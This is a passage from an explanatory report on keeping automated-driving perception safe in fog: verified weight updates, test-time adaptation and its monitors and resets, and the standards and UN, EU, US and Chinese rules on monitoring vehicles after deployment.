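Engineers can also decide before retraining how far the weights may move. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) shows how to compute a region of weights in which the network's performance on its original task is certain to stay above a chosen level. If a weight is allowed to lie between 0.8 and 1.2 and retraining moves it to 1.5, the method sets it to 1.2. The guarantee holds whatever data or training method produced the update.

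In a car, the original task might be driving in clear weather, and the update might train the network to handle fog. The guarantee would prevent a large loss of accuracy in clear weather, but it wouldn't show that the network had improved at all in fog, since an update that changes nothing also satisfies it. The guarantee also covers only average performance, so the new network could miss a particular pedestrian that the old one detected. Engineers estimate that average from a finite sample, which leaves a small probability that the guarantee is wrong.

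Each new task adds its own region, and the weights have to stay where all the regions overlap, which leaves less room to learn. The tests used handwritten digits, small photographs and text, not driving data.

A simpler limit restricts only the size of the change to the weights. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes a cryptographic proof that an update respected such a limit, which an outsider can check without seeing the weights. This could help an assessor who doesn't have access to a carmaker's network. But the bound that a limit on the weights implies for the network's output can be very loose.

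### Networks that retrain themselves while driving

In test-time adaptation, a network updates its weights from the images it receives during use. These images have no labels, so the method can train the network to give more confident answers or use some of the network's own answers as labels.

*FogTTA* (Abedi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the second approach for object detection. One copy of the detector, the teacher, detects objects in a foggy image, and the method keeps detections with a confidence of at least 0.3. A second copy, the student, learns to find the same objects in a heavily altered version of the image. The teacher's weights then move 0.1% of the way towards the student's.

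In synthetic fog, adaptation raised the detection score (mean average precision) from 56.1 to 57.6. A detector trained on labelled foggy images scored 60.8, so adaptation recovered about a third of the difference overall and a quarter for people. The choice of detector mattered much more, since even without adaptation, this detector scored over ten points higher than the best earlier method in the comparison.

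The main danger is that the network trains on its own mistakes. If the teacher misses a pedestrian in fog, the student receives no label there and learns to treat that part of the image as background. Abedi and colleagues give less weight to uncertain labels, but that can't restore a missing label.

Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, adapt networks that also plan the car's path. Their method, P²-TTA, rewards confident perception and adds a check on planning. The check reruns the network on the previous frame to predict the car's current position, then compares that prediction with the actual position. The next table shows how much of the extra error caused by severe synthetic weather P²-TTA removed, averaged over six networks.

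| Condition | Path error removed | Collision rate removed |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 57.6% | 23.3% |
| Snow | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Brightness | 24.7% | 32.2% |

The absolute improvement was sometimes tiny. For the UniAD network, fog had raised the collision rate only from 0.29% to 0.32%, and adaptation lowered it to 0.31%. For the much weaker ST-P3, adaptation lowered the rate from 5.38% to 3.15%.

In UniAD, the updates change about 30,000 of 132 million weights and take 47 milliseconds per frame on a data-centre graphics card. The adapted network still differs from the one the carmaker tested, so an old proof would no longer apply without a new check, and the monitor's recorded region may not match the new activations. Ghalan and colleagues' steering proofs took a few minutes per lap, so a car couldn't repeat one after every frame.

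### Gates, alarms and resets

As safeguards, P²-TTA keeps each adapted weight within 0.005 of a moving average of its recent values and rejects any update that doesn't improve the planning check.

The moving average limits sudden changes but not gradual ones. With the settings used, a weight can move by 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.001 per update. If every update pushed it in the same direction, it could move by 1.0 in 1,000 updates, or 100 seconds at ten frames per second. Limiting how far each weight can move from its original value would prevent this, but would also restrict how much the network can adapt.

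The planning check is a weak test of safety because a network can predict the car's own position well and still miss a pedestrian. When Fang and colleagues adapted UniAD to image noise using this check alone, without rewarding confident perception, the path error fell but the collision rate rose from 0.95% to 0.99%.

The check may be even less informative when the network is driving, because a car that follows the network's plan will usually end up close to where the network predicted, even if the plan was bad. The main tests used recorded drives that the network did not control. The researchers also describe a simulated drive in which the adapted network avoided a collision, but only one. In the recorded drives, they reset the weights for each new scene, so the results don't show what happens after hours of adaptation.

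A network that adapts can also collapse, for example by assigning every image to the same class. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) presents an alarm for this that needs no labels from the road. It estimates errors from the network's uncertainty and recalibrates that estimate on 1,000 stored, labelled images each time the network changes. A fixed threshold would not work, because some adaptation methods make the network more confident whether or not it is right.

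In tests on image classification, the alarm detected a collapse shortly after it began. But the alarm monitors the average error since the start, which can delay detection after a long normal period. Suppose the normal error rate is 10%, the alarm level is 15%, and errors jump to 60% after 1,000 normal steps. Even with perfect knowledge of the errors, the average doesn't pass 15% until 112 steps later. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that the delay may be too long where late detection is harmful. Their guarantee against false alarms also depends on an assumption that nobody can check without labels.

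Adaptation can even hide a change from the monitor. In forecasting tests, *The Premise Is the Problem* found that an adapting model adjusted to a lasting change within 96 time steps, after which its errors looked normal again. The errors of the original, frozen model stayed high, which made them a clearer signal of the change. In realistic conditions, the frozen model also made better forecasts in 29 of 30 comparisons. These tests did not involve cars, but they are a good reason to run a frozen copy of the network for the monitor if the car has enough computing power.

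If adaptation goes wrong, the car can reset the weights. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) proposes resetting them only when the risk of collapse is high, and starting with the layers nearest the output, so that the network keeps more of what it has learned. For a carmaker that relies on a proof, the advantage of a full reset is that it restores the exact weights the proof covers.

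A carmaker could also avoid changing a network's weights while the car is on the road by preparing several fixed networks and switching between them, as Paterson and colleagues suggested for haze. Each network could have its own tests, proof and monitor, but the car would still have to recognise the weather to choose the right one.

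## What do standards and regulators require after deployment?

Most standards and laws require manufacturers to monitor their cars on the road and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Some UN and EU rules also require an automated car to recognise conditions it can't handle. The UN, EU and US rules leave the design of a visibility monitor to the manufacturer and don't set a minimum recall for it.

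### Five voluntary standards

A carmaker does not have to follow these standards unless a law or contract refers to them, though regulators and courts may still treat them as a measure of good practice.

ISO 26262 requires mechanisms that detect dangerous faults while the car is driving and bring the car to a safe state in time. A check for a frozen camera image is one example. The standard does not cover fog, because a working camera that records only grey has no fault. The manufacturer must also collect reports of safety incidents involving faults and act on them.

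ISO 21448 classifies driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. Testing before release can reduce the number of unknown hazards but can't eliminate them. The standard's clause on the operation phase therefore requires a process for observing cars in use, assessing new hazards and responding to them. If drivers report that a car misses motorcycles at tunnel exits, the manufacturer has to assess that risk and may have to retrain the network or restrict the function. A monitor in the car could reduce such a risk, but the standard doesn't require one in every case.

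ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to AI. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which needs less agreement among experts than a full ISO standard. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), it covers dangerous behaviour caused by "output insufficiencies", such as a network missing a pedestrian even though all its hardware works. All About Industries, a trade publication, reports that clause 14 requires continuous safety monitoring during operation, including field data, anomaly detection and controlled software updates. ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't detail particular methods such as deep neural networks, so it gives a carmaker little help in choosing between, say, activation boxes and CUSUM.

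UL 4600, from the US standards body UL, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case and indicators that show, during operation, whether the claims in the safety case still hold. It also calls for evidence that the vehicle can handle leaving its operational design domain (ODD), but sets no minimum performance level for the monitor.

ISO 34503 provides a vocabulary for describing an ODD, which it divides into scenery, environmental conditions and moving road users. It does not require monitoring. The shared vocabulary makes it easier to compare two carmakers' fog limits, but each carmaker still has to choose its own limit and find a way to measure the fog.

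### Why complete requirements don't suit learned perception

Aslam and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 assume engineers can write comprehensive requirements and test the system against them. Perception networks have large training datasets in place of such requirements.

The usual method works well for something like an electric parking brake. If the brake may release only when the driver's belt is fastened and the motor is on, engineers have four combinations to test and can trace each line of code to a requirement. But they can't break down a requirement to detect pedestrians from 50 metres away into smaller requirements for individual neurons.

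When a conventional component fails on the road, engineers can often find the requirement that it violated or that they forgot to write. A neural network that misses a pedestrian in snow may violate an existing requirement. Adding "including in snow" to that requirement won't fix the network without new data, and retraining on that data can change how the network responds in clear weather.

Engineers can partly replace the missing requirements with dataset requirements and measured error rates. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, applies this approach to an object detector and ends with an assurance argument.

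End-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to driving decisions, make the problem harder because they may not produce a list of objects that a monitor could check. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises a Japanese proposal from October 2026 to consider specific UN requirements for such systems. Japan's concerns include that it is difficult to reproduce a decision and to find the root cause of a crash.

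### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. A statistic such as "the cars braked hard 300 times last month" becomes an indicator if the safety case claims that hard braking will occur less than once per 1,000 hours, because the count can then disprove the claim.

Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as crashes and injuries. Leading indicators count warning signs such as near misses, which are more common and so provide evidence sooner. A European Commission paper from October 2026 reports a test of two leading indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes in the SHRP2 dataset. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883. Time to collision, which is the time left before impact if neither vehicle changes speed, scored 0.832.

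If a car calculates these indicators from its own perception, they leave out anything it fails to perceive. For fog, the manufacturer also needs an indicator based on another source, such as radar recordings or human review of the video.

### A safety case for driving in fog

The following example is for a driverless car on a motorway. The test results and limits are invented, but the distances follow from the stopping-distance formula and Koschmieder's equation.

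| Part of the argument | Fog example |
|---|---|
| Claim | In visibility of at least 100 m, the car drives at no more than 60 km/h and stops before hitting any stationary vehicle or person in its lane. |
| Assumption about visibility | True visibility is at least 100 m whenever the car's own estimate is at least 125 m. |
| Evidence for the monitor | In 3,000 test drives into denser fog, the estimate always fell below 125 m within one second. |
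| Field indicator | Late detections, in which the network first detects a stationary object in the lane from less than 54 m away, stay below one per 1,000 hours of driving in fog. |
| Event that refutes the claim | At 60 km/h or less, in measured visibility of over 100 m, the car hits a stationary vehicle that was already in its lane when 54 m away. |

With the same one-second delay and firm braking as in the earlier examples, the car needs about 51 metres to stop from 60 km/h. The network's detection range in this fog is 54 metres, which leaves a margin of 3 metres. The 125-metre limit allows for the car underestimating the fog's density by 20%.

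With no misses in 3,000 drives, the monitor's miss rate is below about 0.1% at 95% confidence. This bound holds only if the drives are independent and take place in fog similar to what customers will drive in.

A late detection doesn't have to end in a collision, because emergency braking at 7 m/s² would stop the car in about 37 metres. Late detections are therefore a useful leading indicator. If the fleet drives 10,000 hours in fog over a winter, the safety case allows about ten of them. Nineteen or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the manufacturer should then stop relying on the claim and restrict driving in fog until it finds the cause.

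Suppose a car estimates visibility at 130 metres and keeps driving, but a roadside instrument measures 60. The claim could still be true, since it covers only visibility of at least 100 metres, but the assumption that the car can tell when visibility is lower has failed. The manufacturer has to correct the visibility estimate or raise the minimum estimate at which the car keeps driving. Retraining the object detector wouldn't fix the problem.

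A real safety case would probably claim a maximum collision rate, because no manufacturer can prove that a car will never hit anything. One crash might not refute that claim, so the manufacturer should decide before release how many crashes would.

### UN rules for automated driving

Countries that use type approval, including the EU's members, have an authority approve each vehicle type before it goes on sale. UN regulations let these countries recognise each other's approvals.

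UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function, and has been in force since 22 January 2021. The United Nations treaty record (2020) lists 57 parties. The original text, reproduced on the legal website Lexploria, allows the function only at up to 60 km/h and only on roads with a physical barrier between opposing traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. Later amendments raised the maximum speed.

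Of the UN rules described here, Regulation 157 comes closest to requiring a fog monitor. It requires a forward detection range of at least 46 metres for the original 60 km/h limit. The system must also have strategies to detect weather that shortens this range and to compensate for it, for example by slowing down or returning control to the driver. The manufacturer describes these strategies and the authority assesses them. The manufacturer must also monitor safety incidents in the field.

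In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum voted for two broader sets of rules on automated driving. The first, UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force. UN News expected it to take effect in roughly one month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), but the UN's official notification (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July 2026 to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect around the end of January 2027.

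The forum also established a global technical regulation, GTR No. 26, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). The regulation includes countries without type approval, such as the United States, but does not bind carmakers by itself. As NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains, each participating country has to start its own process to adopt all or part of it, and can notify the UN if it finds that it cannot.

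*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the US law firm Sidley, describes the draft global regulation. The manufacturer must define the operational design domain (ODD), including weather and lighting, and submit a safety case. It must also monitor its cars in service, report safety-relevant events and use what it learns to update its hazard analysis. The draft sets no numerical performance requirements and mandates no particular technology.

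According to Consumer Reports (2026), the draft also calls for the car to manage the boundaries of its ODD and reach a minimal risk condition where necessary. A car can't do that in fog unless an onboard system detects that the fog has become too dense. In practice, the rules therefore require some kind of runtime monitor, but the manufacturer chooses its design and argues in the safety case that it is good enough.

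Manufacturers must report serious events to the authority quickly, while wider trends go into periodic reports. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the US, says the draft's thresholds for significant events include an injury that needs medical attention and damage that requires towing. A car that drives through fog beyond its limits without crashing would meet neither threshold. Periodic reports might still reveal the problem, if the manufacturer's indicators can detect it.

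Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) suggests that a manufacturer may not have to change the ODD when its cars enter a new area within the existing limits, provided it has considered the conditions there. Those conditions should include how often fog occurs, because the network's overall miss rate depends on it.

### Software updates and EU law

UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, covers software updates, including new network weights. The manufacturer must keep track of the software in each car and check before release whether an update affects safety or an approved function. If it affects the approval, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority. The regulation doesn't require a runtime monitor or specify how to re-verify a retrained network.

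In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed a different approach for AI, an audited management system that would cover data, training, changes and monitoring in operation. Its stated advantages include avoiding AI-specific product tests and new approvals for model updates. Skipping new approvals would speed up a fix for poor performance in fog, but it would also let a harmful update reach the road without an outside check.

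*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets EU type-approval rules specifically for fully automated vehicles. It is in force, most recently in a version consolidated on 24 March 2026. It requires the system to recognise when the conditions of its ODD no longer hold, and the manufacturer to report on safety in service.

The EU AI Act adds little directly, because it exempts vehicles under EU type approval from most of its duties for high-risk AI. It does require the European Commission to take the Act's technical requirements into account when writing new vehicle rules. Those requirements cover risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness. They don't include the Act's duty to monitor high-risk systems after sale, so a carmaker's monitoring duties come from vehicle law.

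UN Regulation 171 sets separate rules for driver assistance systems. According to the version on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, these systems assist the driver "but never replace the driver". The regulation allows for the possibility that a system might fail to recognise certain environmental conditions, and the driver remains responsible for control. The manufacturer must still monitor and report safety-critical events.

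### Crash reports and recalls in the United States

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal law doesn't require them to install a visibility monitor. NHTSA mostly acts after vehicles are on the road. Since 2021 it has ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or Level 2 driver assistance. In May 2026, NHTSA asked for approval to reinstate this data collection for three years with fewer reporting requirements (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026).

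Crash reports alone provide little information about a monitor. Consumer Reports wants them to include whether the car was outside its ODD and whether it asked the driver to take over or began to stop. It also wants the number of miles driven with the system on, because crash counts are hard to interpret without mileage.

NHTSA has stronger power over safety defects. A manufacturer that finds one must tell the agency within five working days and repair the cars free of charge, and NHTSA can order a recall if the manufacturer refuses. A monitor that warns too late could count as a defect even though no rule required the monitor. This is the issue in the open Tesla investigation.

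NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, and the new version may include chapters on safety cases and continuous monitoring. The public can comment until at least 31 July 2027, so the final version is unlikely to appear before then.

### A stopping requirement in China

China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It covers Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles and will apply to new types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If the driver of a Level 3 car doesn't respond to a takeover request, the car must manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition and be able to change lanes to do so, which addresses the danger of stopping in a motorway lane in fog.

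### Should regulators test the monitor?

Consumer Reports argues for enforceable standards and independent assessment, because a safety case that nobody outside the company checks may become a "documentation exercise". In its 2024 survey, 59% of US adults strongly supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles and another 20% somewhat supported one. Public support doesn't show that such a test would work. But a common test would let regulators compare cars, which is hard when each safety case uses different measures.

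The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants regulators to set safety objectives and let manufacturers choose how to meet them. It warns that detailed documentation rules could slow improvements and that no country currently has the expertise to assess safety cases as deeply as the UN draft expects. Prescribing one type of monitor would be a mistake because the best type varies so much between conditions. A car with radar may also need a different monitor from one that uses cameras alone.

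Both sides complain that the UN's benchmark, a "competent and careful human driver", has no objective measure. The carmakers themselves ask for performance metrics based on driving scenarios, but they object mainly to approval before sale and to rules about their internal processes.

A regulator could test what the car does without prescribing how its monitor works. On a track with measured fog, the car would have to slow down in time or warn its driver. The test should also include runs in clear weather, or a monitor that always raises an alarm would pass. Glare and dust need separate runs, and the exact conditions should vary so that manufacturers can't tune a threshold to one known fog density.

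Such a test would catch bad monitors, but passing it wouldn't certify a monitor as good. A monitor that misses one fog bank in five would still pass ten independent runs about 11% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that recall is at least 95% takes 59 runs per condition without a miss. Regulators would still need field data to find rarer failures, but a few dozen runs per condition seem a modest amount of testing for a system that a carmaker may install in millions of cars.
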